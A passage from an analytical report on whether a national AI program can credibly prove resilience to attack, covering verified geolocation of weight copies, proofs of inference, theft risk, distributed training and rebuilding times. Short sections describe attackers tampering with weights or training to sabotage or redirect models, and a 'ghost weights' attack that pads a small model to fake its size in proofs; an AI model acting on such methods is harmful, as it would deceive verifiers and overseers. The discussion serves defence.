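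But the copies might all be in the same room. *File Geolocation via Anchor Timestamping* (Maram, Bentov and colleagues, 2021) points out that storage networks can prove they hold several replicas but not that the replicas are on separate systems, so a single local catastrophe could destroy them all. This is the most important gap for a program that fears attack.

Response times can partly show where a copy is stored, because no signal travels faster than light. An answer that arrives 10 milliseconds after the question can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away. Internet connections are slower than light, so methods such as the one in *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) first use computers at known locations to measure how delay relates to distance, and then locate an unknown computer from several directions. A dishonest host can seem farther away by delaying its answers, but it can't answer sooner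 than its distance allows. *Proofs of Data Residency* adds a second step, which establishes that the server has the file on its own drives and isn't fetching it from elsewhere.

Maram and colleagues' system, GoAT, needs no trusted examiner because it uses public servers that issue signed timestamps. The storage provider gets a timestamp from a nearby server, uses it to determine which pieces of the file to read, and has the result timestamped again. A short enough interval between the two timestamps shows that the file was near the server. GoAT can locate a file to within a radius of about 1,000 kilometers, which, according to the *GoAT* project page, is enough to show that there are replicas in the United States, Asia and Europe. The project describes its code as an academic prototype not meant for deployment.

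That low precision suits a developer that fears attack. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometers covers about 3.1 million square kilometers, roughly a third of the area of the United States, so a developer could use three such circles to prove that the copies were far apart without giving a rival a location precise enough to attack. But a copy has to be online to answer, so the safest backup, an encrypted drive in a vault with no network connection, can't take part in a timing test.

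### Is it the frontier model?

None of these methods shows what is in the file. A developer could pass every test with three well-separated copies of an obsolete model, or of random numbers.

A proof of inference could show that the file contains a capable model. It proves mathematically that a committed set of weights produces a particular answer to a particular prompt, and the rival can check it without having the weights or running the model. The developer would commit to its weights, the rival would then choose difficult questions, and the developer would return the answers with proofs. If the answers were as good as those of the best known models, the committed file would have to be a frontier model, or close to one. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such proofs to let developers of secret models prove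 their benchmark results.

The cost has fallen a great deal since then. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. This takes about 50 times as long as running the model. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then at the slowest rate Solberg measured for this model, proving an exam of 100 questions at 10,000 tokens each would take about 420 processor-hours for a two-trillion-parameter model and cost around $1,000. No one has demonstrated a proof at that size, but a government could easily afford one even at a hundred times the estimated cost.

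Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than computation. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it has proved outputs of a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, but only for passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof checks a single token, and answers to hard questions often run to many thousands of tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the computation FlashProve needs at about 72 times that of reading the prompt normally, and notes that the model's architecture must be public. A developer would therefore have to tell its rival how many layers its best model has and how wide they are. Song's design aims to hide the architecture too, but its proof of a complete reply used a model with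 only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song lists models of 30 billion or more as future work.

Song also objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, as does Sable, which is not quite the version customers use. This matters less here because a rival only needs to know that the stored file is highly capable, and Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

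A valid proof doesn't establish that the model is as large as the developer says. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how to pad a small model with "ghost weights". Some of the added layers pass their input through unchanged, and others are wide but carry a signal in only a small part of their width. The proofs are valid for the large architecture, but the padded model gives the same answers as the small one. A rival should therefore ignore the declared size and judge only the answers.

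Even a perfect exam can compare the file only with models the rival knows about. If the developer has a stronger model that it hasn't released, the rival can't tell whether the backup is that model or the public one. The developer could prove that it is the stronger model only by showing how capable that model is, and that capability may be what the rival fears. Proofs of training, which aim to show that a file came from a particular training process, could help. But *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests them only on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so a two-trillion-parameter model would take about three days at that rate.

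Some chips can certify what software they are running, which takes less computation than a mathematical proof. But the rival would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. American officials have little reason to trust a certificate that depends on Huawei's secret keys, and Chinese officials have the same problem with American companies. According to the AViD workshop report, the technology also offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and generally isn't practical yet for models of several terabytes.

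### More copies to steal

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, identifies about 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights. It recommends moving all copies onto a limited number of closely monitored systems and allowing fewer people to access them. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarizes one of the dangers as additional copies that nobody monitors properly. A government that boasts of many copies tells thieves that there are many places to try, and the rival it wants to deter may be the most capable thief.

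The two risks change at different rates as the number of copies grows. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of destroying each copy, thieves have a 2% chance a year of stealing each one, and all these events are independent.

| Copies | Chance that an attack destroys all of them | Chance that thieves steal at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
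| 20 | Almost zero | 33% |

Even if an attack were certain and losing the weights were as bad as having them stolen, the developer should stop at three copies. A fourth would reduce the risk of loss by 0.6 percentage points but raise the risk of theft by nearly 2 points.

Encryption greatly reduces the conflict for copies kept only in storage. A thief who steals an encrypted file gains nothing without the key, which is short enough to write on a card. The developer can split the key among five vaults so that any three can restore it. It has to protect the key as carefully as it would have protected the weights, because losing it would make every copy useless. Copies that are ready to run at several sites are harder to protect, since the chips normally have to work with unencrypted weights.

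RAND also suggested physically limiting the bandwidth between systems that hold weights and the outside world, so that stealing the weights would take a long time. The limit would slow backups too. Over a 10-megabit-per-second link, copying the 2 TB file would take about 18 days, and a 24 TB checkpoint more than seven months. A developer with such a limit can't evacuate its weights over that link when an attack begins, so it needs a separate protected link to the backup site or staff who carry drives there.

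Developers' security rules have tightened since 2024 but still fall short of what RAND thought necessary against the strongest states. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the company's May 2025 protections, which are partly meant to prevent theft of its weights. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry reach roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but says that Anthropic can't commit to this alone. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the company's April 2026 rules, reports a new standard for misuse risks that adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, who are weaker opponents than a rival government.

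RAND judged in 2024 that developers could not yet protect models connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records some progress. In May the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It also added goals for the physical security of data centers as it builds more of its own. Every additional site with working weights will have to meet these rising standards, so ready-to-run copies will become more expensive. RAND's advice to keep few copies therefore still holds for ready-to-run weights, but it is compatible with keeping a few encrypted backups.

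### Copying a corrupted file

Spare copies protect against loss of the weights but not against errors in them. If an attacker alters the weights before the developer copies them, every copy will contain the alteration. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) raises the possibility that very sophisticated attackers will modify models after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the models serve the attackers' goals. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts both theft and malicious modification of weights as critical safety incidents.

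A developer can fairly easily protect a finished model against tampering by computing a hash of the weights as soon as training ends and checking each copy against it before use. The check takes about half an hour for 2 TB at a gigabyte a second. If the developer publishes the hash, an attacker inside its network can't replace the published hash along with the weights.

This fails if the attacker got in before the developer computed the code, for instance by altering the training data or software. The developer then needs a checkpoint from before the tampering. If an attacker interferes in the sixth week of a training run and the developer notices at the end of the tenth, a checkpoint from the end of the fifth week limits the loss to five weeks of work. A developer that kept only the latest few checkpoints would lose all ten weeks. Weekly checkpoints of 24 TB from a 17-week run would fit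 on 17 large hard drives, so keeping them is cheap. The developer may struggle to identify the last clean checkpoint, especially if the tampering was subtle enough to look like an ordinary disappointing result.

The delay from tampering therefore depends mainly on how long it goes unnoticed. Some tools shorten this time for models in use. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to take compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it runs. Anyone who has the correct model can compare the fingerprints against it to find unauthorized changes, so the owner could run this check but a rival could not. Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its models in regular use come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one harmless glitch so far. Both tools compare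 the running model with a reference copy, so neither would detect that the reference was already corrupt. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI search them for signs of sabotage, which is better suited to detecting tampering during training.

A developer can't prove to a rival that its weights haven't been tampered with, because that would require proving a negative. The rival may also know more about any tampering than the developer does. If the rival's agents have altered the weights, or it believes they have, it will expect the spare copies to be as damaged as the original.

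## Training one model across distant sites

Dispersed data centers shorten the delay from an attack only if the surviving sites can take over the lost site's work. Some work, such as answering users' questions, moves easily, but a large training run normally needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. If no surviving site is big enough to finish the run alone, the developer has to spread it across several of them, which is called distributed training.

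Writers often use the same term for community projects in which strangers pool their chips over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose calling those projects decentralized. Much of the public evidence comes from these projects, because they use similar methods with far fewer chips.

### Why ordinary training keeps chips in step

Developers usually split the training data among many groups of chips. Each group holds a full copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of text and computes a gradient, which gives the change in each parameter that would reduce the error. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies are identical when the next step begins. A step may take a few seconds, and a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more.

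No group of chips can start the next step until the slowest has sent its results. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) notes that one chip running 10% slow slows the whole run by 10%, and that one failed chip among 100,000 can force all of them to restart from the last checkpoint. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, large-scale training assumes a fast network with a fixed layout, uniform chips, and hardware that fails only occasionally and recoverably. The destruction of a data center would break the last of these assumptions because the hardware could not be recovered.

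Frontier developers still train this way. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models at a site in New Albany, Ohio, where several buildings work as a single machine. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site will eventually have about a million chips working in lockstep, and that a fault in one server can slow or stop an entire job. During Muse Wonder's training, Meta had one interruption for every 47,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 chips would have had one about every 28 minutes.

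Meta nevertheless spent more than 85% of its computing time on useful training, a measure called "goodput", during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Other developers have also become good at handling small faults. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a network design in OpenAI and Microsoft's largest clusters that lets training continue through many network failures that would once have interrupted it. But being able to route around a broken cable or replace a server doesn't help much if the whole data center is destroyed.

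### Eight sites can be worse than one

Spreading a run over several sites can make it less reliable. If a run needs eight sites at once, and each is independently up 95% of the time, the run can proceed only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). With the same chips at one site with the same uptime, it could proceed 95% of the time.

If the sites can instead carry on without each other, an average of 95% of the chips would be working, as at the single site. If an attack destroyed one of the eight sites with 70 days of training left, the other seven would have seven-eighths of the capacity and finish in 80 days.

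| Arrangement | Time to finish 70 days of work, with ordinary outages | If an attack destroys one site |
|---|---|---|
| One large site | 74 days | The run stops until the developer finds as many chips elsewhere |
| Eight sites, all needed at once | 106 days | The run stops until the developer sets it up again on seven |
| Eight independent sites | 74 days | The run continues and takes 84 days |

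The outcome in the middle row is not as bad as it looks, because a developer with a recent checkpoint at another site could restart the lock-step run on the remaining seven sites. With the same ordinary outages, the run would finish in about 115 days. The attack would then add about nine days to the 106 the run would take without it, close to the ten it adds for independent sites. The developer would also lose time reconfiguring the run, which could take an hour if engineers have practiced and weeks if they have not. Against a single attack, preparation therefore matters about as much as the training method.

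### Training apart and merging

Low-communication methods let each site train alone for many steps and merge the results only occasionally. The best known is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

1. Every site starts with the same weights, w.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps, perhaps 100, and ends with slightly different weights.
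3. Each site works out its change, Δ, by subtracting w from its final weights, and sends it to be merged.
4. The merging program computes new shared weights, w + η × (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + …), where p is each site's share of the data and η sets how far to move.
5. Every site adopts the new weights and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two equal sites move it to 1.10 and 1.06. The average change is 0.08, so with η at 0.7 the new shared value is 1.00 + 0.7 × 0.08 = 1.056. In practice the merging program also adds momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the current one and makes the final model much better.

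Merging less often greatly reduces communication between sites. If a site training the two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples sent 2 bytes per parameter at every step, it would send 32 trillion bits each time. At five seconds a step, that requires a continuous 6.4 terabits a second. Merging every 100 steps reduces this to 64 gigabits a second.

The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the others at each merge. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, removes the long pauses by sending the model in pieces while training continues, but a failed site can still hold up the rest.

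### What Google DeepMind tested

In April 2026 Google DeepMind published a version that removes the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. A separate program, the synchronizer, collects pieces of the model from whichever learners are ready, merges them, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. It can proceed with only one learner, though it normally allows the others a short grace period. A learner that has been away for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

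The published results mix simulations with real training.

| Measure | Decoupled DiLoCo | Conventional training | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodput with 1.2 million chips | 88% | 27%, or 58% if the run can shrink and regrow | Simulation |
| Bandwidth needed between eight data centers | 0.84 gigabits a second | 198 gigabits a second | Simulation |
| Average text benchmark score, 5-billion-parameter model | 69.8 | 70.1 | Real training, with simulated failures for Decoupled DiLoCo |
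| Speed of a 12-billion-parameter run over four US regions | About the same as in one place | More than 20 times slower | Real run |

The contrast between 88% and 27% overstates the advantage. The 27% is for a run that cannot continue on fewer chips. Developers already have "elastic" methods that can, and these reach 58% in the same simulation. The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. Meta's figure of 47,000 chip-hours means more than five years between failures for each chip. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 220,000 do in the simulation, and elastic training would have a goodput of 80% to 88%. The comparison is rough, because the two companies use different chips and may count interruptions differently.

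The benchmark experiments trained real models, but a simulated log of events determined which chips counted as lost. More importantly for resilience, these simulated failures are random faults from which chips soon return, whereas an attack on a data center removes many chips at once, possibly for good. The team's "chaos engineering" tests, which deliberately broke parts of the system, come closer to an attack. According to the company's summary, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), training continued after the loss of entire learners, which later rejoined.

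The bandwidth figures are for a model with only 5 billion parameters and one-second steps. They also assume that updates are compressed from 16 bits per value to 4. Without that compression, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits a second. A frontier model would need far more bandwidth under either method, but the ratio between the two methods' requirements, about 236 to 1, would change less.

The 12-billion-parameter run is the strongest evidence that the method works over long distances. Its eight learners were spread across the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large conventional run would arrange more bandwidth. For this run, they report results on speed and do not describe testing the effect of switching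 off a region.

The design has two weaknesses that matter more against an attacker than against ordinary faults. The synchronizer runs on standard processors, which the team chose for their stability, but an attacker could destroy the building that houses them. A developer worried about attack would want a standby synchronizer at another site. Every learner also holds a working copy of the model, and at the 2% annual risk of theft per copy used earlier, eight copies have a 15% chance of at least one theft a year.

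### A run that lost real sites

The nearest public equivalent to losing a site is an experiment by Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), described in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*. They used a DiLoCo-style method to train one model across the supercomputers Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, which are up to 7,400 kilometers apart. Each supercomputer schedules its own jobs and ends them when they reach their time limit, so the team designed the run to continue with any number of sites.

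Sites dropped out four times during a run of almost 24 hours, in some cases because a job crashed, and by the end only Snellius was still training. The system divided the training data into blocks, assigned them to the sites, and reassigned a block if the site holding it stopped responding. When Frontier's first job failed while holding nine blocks, LUMI took over five and Frontier's restarted job took the other four. The system withdrew 25 of its 2,070 assignments, or 1.2%, and trained on no block twice.

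The model had only 0.6 billion parameters and performed worse than one the team trained at a single site. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words at each point, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the single-site model. The system also relied on one coordinating machine. The experiment is good evidence that a training run can survive the departure of real sites, but it only weakly suggests that a frontier developer could manage this without a serious loss of quality.

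### What spreading a run costs

Copies of a model that are trained separately diverge, and averaging several good copies can produce a worse model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares them to hikers descending two parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Google DeepMind found almost no penalty with eight copies on models of up to 9 billion parameters. These findings may both be right, since the penalty appears to shrink as models grow, but nobody has published a test near frontier size.

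Rahman combines the published experiments into a model of efficiency:

C_local = C × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep

C is the computation the chips perform, and C_local is the amount that would have produced the same result at a single site. The three factors account for losses from each site training alone for H steps between merges, from compressing the updates, and from merging copies that learned from different data. Rahman estimates the first factor as 1 − α log₁₀ H, with α about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters, so 50 steps between merges means a loss of about 9%. Compression loses about 1%. Merging usually causes the largest loss, and its factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. When several sites share one copy of the model because none can hold it alone, a fourth factor applies.

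| Training computation to match (operations) | Small sites needed | Efficiency (η) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.80 | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.37 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 0.15 | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 0.39 | $3.8 billion |

Efficiency falls steeply as the number of separately trained copies grows. It recovers in the last two rows because the sites work in groups that share a copy and merge every three steps. Rahman was studying whether a developer could evade regulation, so nearly all the sites have the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips or less and ordinary internet connections. They also have too little memory for a large model. After a further adjustment for the memory limit, the run in the last row is equivalent to only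 about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at a single site. A national program with eight large data centers and fast links would avoid most of these losses.

The model's main weakness is extrapolation. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger. The table is reliable evidence that efficiency falls as copies are added, but much weaker evidence of how much efficiency a frontier run would lose.

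A developer can treat this loss as insurance against an attack. If spreading a run over eight sites reduced efficiency by 10%, a 100-day run would take 111 days even if nobody attacked. Suppose that losing a single main site would set the developer back 12 months, whereas losing one of eight would set it back about ten days. The extra 11 days are then worthwhile if the chance of an attack during the run is more than about 3%. But if another site is large enough to finish the run, the developer can protect itself with less delay by training at one site in the ordinary way, keeping checkpoints elsewhere and preparing the other site to take over.

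Some parts of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Sites can produce the answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need little contact with each other. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that collected answers from more than 800 machines this way. The more of a frontier model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the less losing one site should disrupt it.

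### Frontier runs across several sites

A developer can also spread a run across sites without giving up lock-step training, if it buys enough fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber ring would connect them. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and each training step would take about five seconds.

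To keep the slowdown below 5%, the sites have to synchronize in under a quarter of a second. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. Sending the updates at 6 petabits a second, about 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

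Epoch designed this network to get around power shortages, though it would make the training run more fragile. If each of the 23 sites were up 95% of the time and outages were independent, all of them would be up at once only 31% of the time. At 99% each, that would rise to 79%. Epoch acknowledges that the links add points of failure. But the largest site would have only about 8% of the capacity. If the developer could quickly reconnect the ring without it, losing that site with 70 days left would lengthen the run by about six days.

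Companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data center. Patel and colleagues say that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra this way, and Kryś and colleagues say the same of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5, though the companies have not said how far apart the data centers were. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Nearby buildings offer some protection against a fire or a single missile, but not against the failure of a regional grid.

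Published low-communication runs are much smaller than frontier runs. The largest that Rahman found trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, and used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 1,000 times as many. In December 2025, Epoch found that the computation used in decentralized runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubted this would happen because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips.

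That gap is better evidence of volunteers' resources than of what a large company could do. Google has both the method and the chips, and might have made much larger runs than it has published. But an outside government could only guess whether it had, and a run that nobody outside the company knows about does not make a claim of resilience more credible.

### What a rival can check from outside

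The claim "We can train across many sites" might mean that the training method works, that the program has linked its sites, or that its most important run would survive the loss of a site. A rival can test some of these claims much more fully than others.

Anyone with enough chips can test the method, because the papers explain it in detail. Researchers outside Google have built on it in an experiment on three supercomputers. A rival could repeat the work in its own data centers without trusting the other government. But a fragile program can point to the same papers as a resilient one, so the method's success shouldn't change the rival's estimate of which it faces. Small experiments also don't show whether the method works at frontier scale, and testing that would cost a rival about as much as a frontier run.

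Revealing unpublished methods would help the rival too, and companies are already reluctant to share them. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers had effectively stopped publishing their techniques for surviving hardware failures.

Outsiders can see some of the links between sites. Building Epoch's network would require laying about 120 pairs of fibers between neighboring sites, mostly along highways, and getting permits in many states. Companies also advertise their links. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that WhiteFibre joined two data centers 83 kilometers apart over 12 strands of fiber leased from the network company Zayo, and sells them to customers as a single cluster. Such links are becoming common. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell pursuing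 networks that join clusters in different regions.

The visible links between sites are a poor guide to resilience, however. Heavy fiber suggests lock-step training, which may stop when any one site fails. Low-communication training tolerates failures better but can use ordinary connections that are hard to detect. Google DeepMind's four-region run, for example, needed no new cables. A rival therefore couldn't conclude from a lack of special fiber that the sites worked separately, or from heavy fiber that the run would survive the loss of a site.

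Suppose 90% of resilient programs and 45% of fragile ones have visible links between their sites. In the earlier example, seeing the links would raise the rival's estimate that the program is resilient from 40% to 57%, well short of the 75% at which it would hold back. Publishing detailed maps of the fiber would improve the evidence only slightly and show an attacker where the connections run.

### A witnessed drill

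Only a drill like the switch-off test described earlier could show that the frontier run would survive losing a site. The witnesses would choose the site, and the developer would cut it off during the run. A resilient program could accept the delay, because cutting off one of eight independent sites for a week would set the run back by about 21 hours. A run that needed all eight would lose the whole week unless engineers managed to reconfigure it.

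One drill at one site is not enough. If the run secretly depends on something at a single site, such as the synchronizer or the only full set of training data, a drill at a randomly chosen site has a one-in-eight chance of exposing it. Cutting off each site in turn for a week would expose it for certain, and the run would lose about seven days of progress in total. These drills would still not show what happens if any of the 28 possible pairs of sites failed together.

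The drill has to remove everything an attack would remove. If the developer only disconnects the chosen site from the network, the site's engineers can still phone their colleagues and explain how to fix the problem. The site's staff should therefore stay out of contact too, and the site should power down, which a rival could confirm by satellite.

The witnesses would also need to see how many chips were working on the run and how large the model was. Otherwise, a fragile program could pass easily by using published methods to train a small model across several sites while its frontier run stayed in one building. The developer could commit to a checkpoint before the drill and another after it, so inspectors could later confirm that training had advanced. Mathematical proofs of training can't yet replace the witnesses, because researchers have tested them only on much smaller models.

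Even a successful drill reveals how much a site contributes. If training slows by 30% when a site goes offline, that site had about 30% of the run's capacity. Drills at every site would let the rival rank them by importance. The two governments could limit this by agreeing in advance on an acceptable slowdown, such as 20%, and having the witnesses report only whether the run stayed within it. The rival would then learn that losing any one site would slow the run by at most 20%, but not which loss would slow it most.

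## Rebuilding after an attack

A training run that survives the loss of a site continues with fewer chips, so the program stays behind until it replaces them. Fast reconstitution is the hardest of the four resilience claims to prove because it is a forecast. A rival can photograph a data center or audit a stored file today, but it cannot inspect repairs that have not begun.

### What returns in hours, months and years

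The parts of an AI program take very different times to restore.

| What has to come back | How long it takes | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and checkpoints | Hours | Whether a copy survives elsewhere |
| An interrupted training run | An hour to several weeks | Whether engineers have practiced moving it |
| Chips reassigned from other work | Weeks to months | Contracts, law and how easily software moves between types of chip |
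| Damaged power, cooling and buildings | Months, sometimes longer | Spare parts, crews and safety from further attack |
| Newly ordered chips | Half a year or more | The length of the factory's queue |
| Large power transformers | About two and a half years | Manufacturers' backlogs |
| A new data center | Four months to over two years | Whether a building and a power connection already exist |
| A new chip factory | Nearly three to four years | Specialized tools and trained staff |

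Transformers, which convert grid electricity to a voltage a site can use, are a common bottleneck. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large one at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025.

Construction times for data centers vary more. xAI got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory building and brought in temporary gas turbines. The first phase of Khazna's data center in Ajman was due to take over two years. Chip factories take longest. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needed about three and a half years to get its first Arizona plant from groundbreaking to volume production, and 32 months for a plant in Japan that makes less advanced chips.

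A program can sometimes work around the slowest item instead of waiting for it. If an attack wrecks a building's power supply but spares the servers, the developer can move them to another building. Servers and networks make up about two-thirds of a site's cost, so saving them preserves most of the investment. But the other building needs spare power and cooling, and few developers leave those unused.

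### Six months in the Gulf

The best recent evidence on repairs comes from the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in March 2026. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centers near enough to take over from one another after a fire or power cut. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third, in Bahrain, from a drone that landed nearby. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes put two of the three Emirati zones out of action at once and impaired one in Bahrain. Customers who had planned for the loss of only one zone were left without a working plan.

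AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the repair time. 404 Media reported that the company first expected to restore connections within several hours, then said that recovery would take at least a day. On 2 March it called the recovery "prolonged", and Fortune (2026) quoted its account of damaged structures, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. On 30 April it expected repairs to take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). On 15 September, six months after the strikes, AWS gave up on recovering what it had hosted only in one of the Emirati zones, and the Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

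Some of that deterioration came from new damage. Tom's Hardware reported another strike on Bahrain a few weeks after the first, and one in early April that left several zones completely down. The original forecasts would probably have been too optimistic anyway, since the company had changed its estimate from hours to "prolonged" within about two days, before either of those strikes.

AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, but each customer was responsible for making those backups. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) describes customers having to move their work elsewhere. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some data was permanently lost.

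Lack of money probably doesn't explain the slow repairs, because Haranas puts Amazon's planned infrastructure spending for 2026 at $220 billion. Amazon could serve its customers from other continents, so it had little commercial reason to rebuild quickly in a place where drones might return. A government that depended on a site would try harder. The case is weak evidence of how fast a determined state could rebuild, but good evidence that an owner's early estimate deserves little trust, even when the owner has a strong incentive to get it right. A government could sincerely promise its rival that it would recover within weeks and be wrong by half a year.

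The strikes have also led the UAE to consider building data centers underground, Tom's Hardware reports. That would make a loss less likely, but a damaged site might take longer to repair.

### When new chips keep arriving

A country can recover lost computing capacity without repairing anything if enough new chips are already on order. Suppose its stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, doubles every T months, and an attack destroys a share f of that stock. Over the next T months, scheduled deliveries add as much computing power as the country had before the attack. Even if it lost every chip, it would be back to its old capacity after T months. For smaller losses, deliveries only have to replace f, so the stock returns to its old level after

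t = T × log₂(1 + f)

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. If a country's stock had been growing at that rate and new chips kept arriving on schedule after an attack, it would regain its old capacity in about four months after losing half its chips, or six and a half after losing 90%. If the stock had been doubling only every ten months, recovery would take about six and nine months. A national program may grow faster or slower than the world average, and China's access to chips is more restricted than America's.

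A country that has rebuilt its computing stock to the old level is still behind schedule, because the stock would have kept growing without the attack. The delay is what matters to a rival. One example is a project that needs a fixed amount of computation, uses the whole stock, and would have finished in 12 months with deliveries on schedule. The table uses the seven-month doubling time.

| Share of chips lost | Time to regain the old capacity | Delay if deliveries continue | Delay if deliveries stop completely |
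|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 11 months |
| 30% | 2.6 months | 1.1 months | 21 months |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 1.9 months | 34 months |
| 90% | 6.5 months | 3.6 months | 18 years |

If deliveries continue, even destroying 90% of the chips would delay the project by far less than the 12 months that the rival in the earlier examples needs. If deliveries stop, the project would run 11 months late even with no chips lost, because it was counting on hardware that had not yet arrived. Losing 5% of the chips would then be enough to reach 12 months.

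The earlier calculation for dispersed data centers, in which losing half the capacity delayed a 12-month project by 12 months, assumed a fixed stock of chips. A growing stock makes a program much more resilient, but also more dependent on its few chip suppliers.

Partial interruptions have smaller effects. If deliveries fell to half their planned level, a country would need seven months to regain half its stock and about ten to regain 90%. If deliveries stopped and then resumed at the rate they had reached before stopping, each month of interruption would add a month to the recovery.

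The formula also assumes that someone will pay for the new chips and that there will be data centers to house them. Chips ordered for a half-finished data center can't be used until the building has power. Growth can't continue at this pace forever, either. If the stock doubled only every two years, a country would take 14 months to regain half its chips and 22 to regain 90%, so a claim of fast recovery that is true in 2026 could become false as growth slows.

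### A model of national delay

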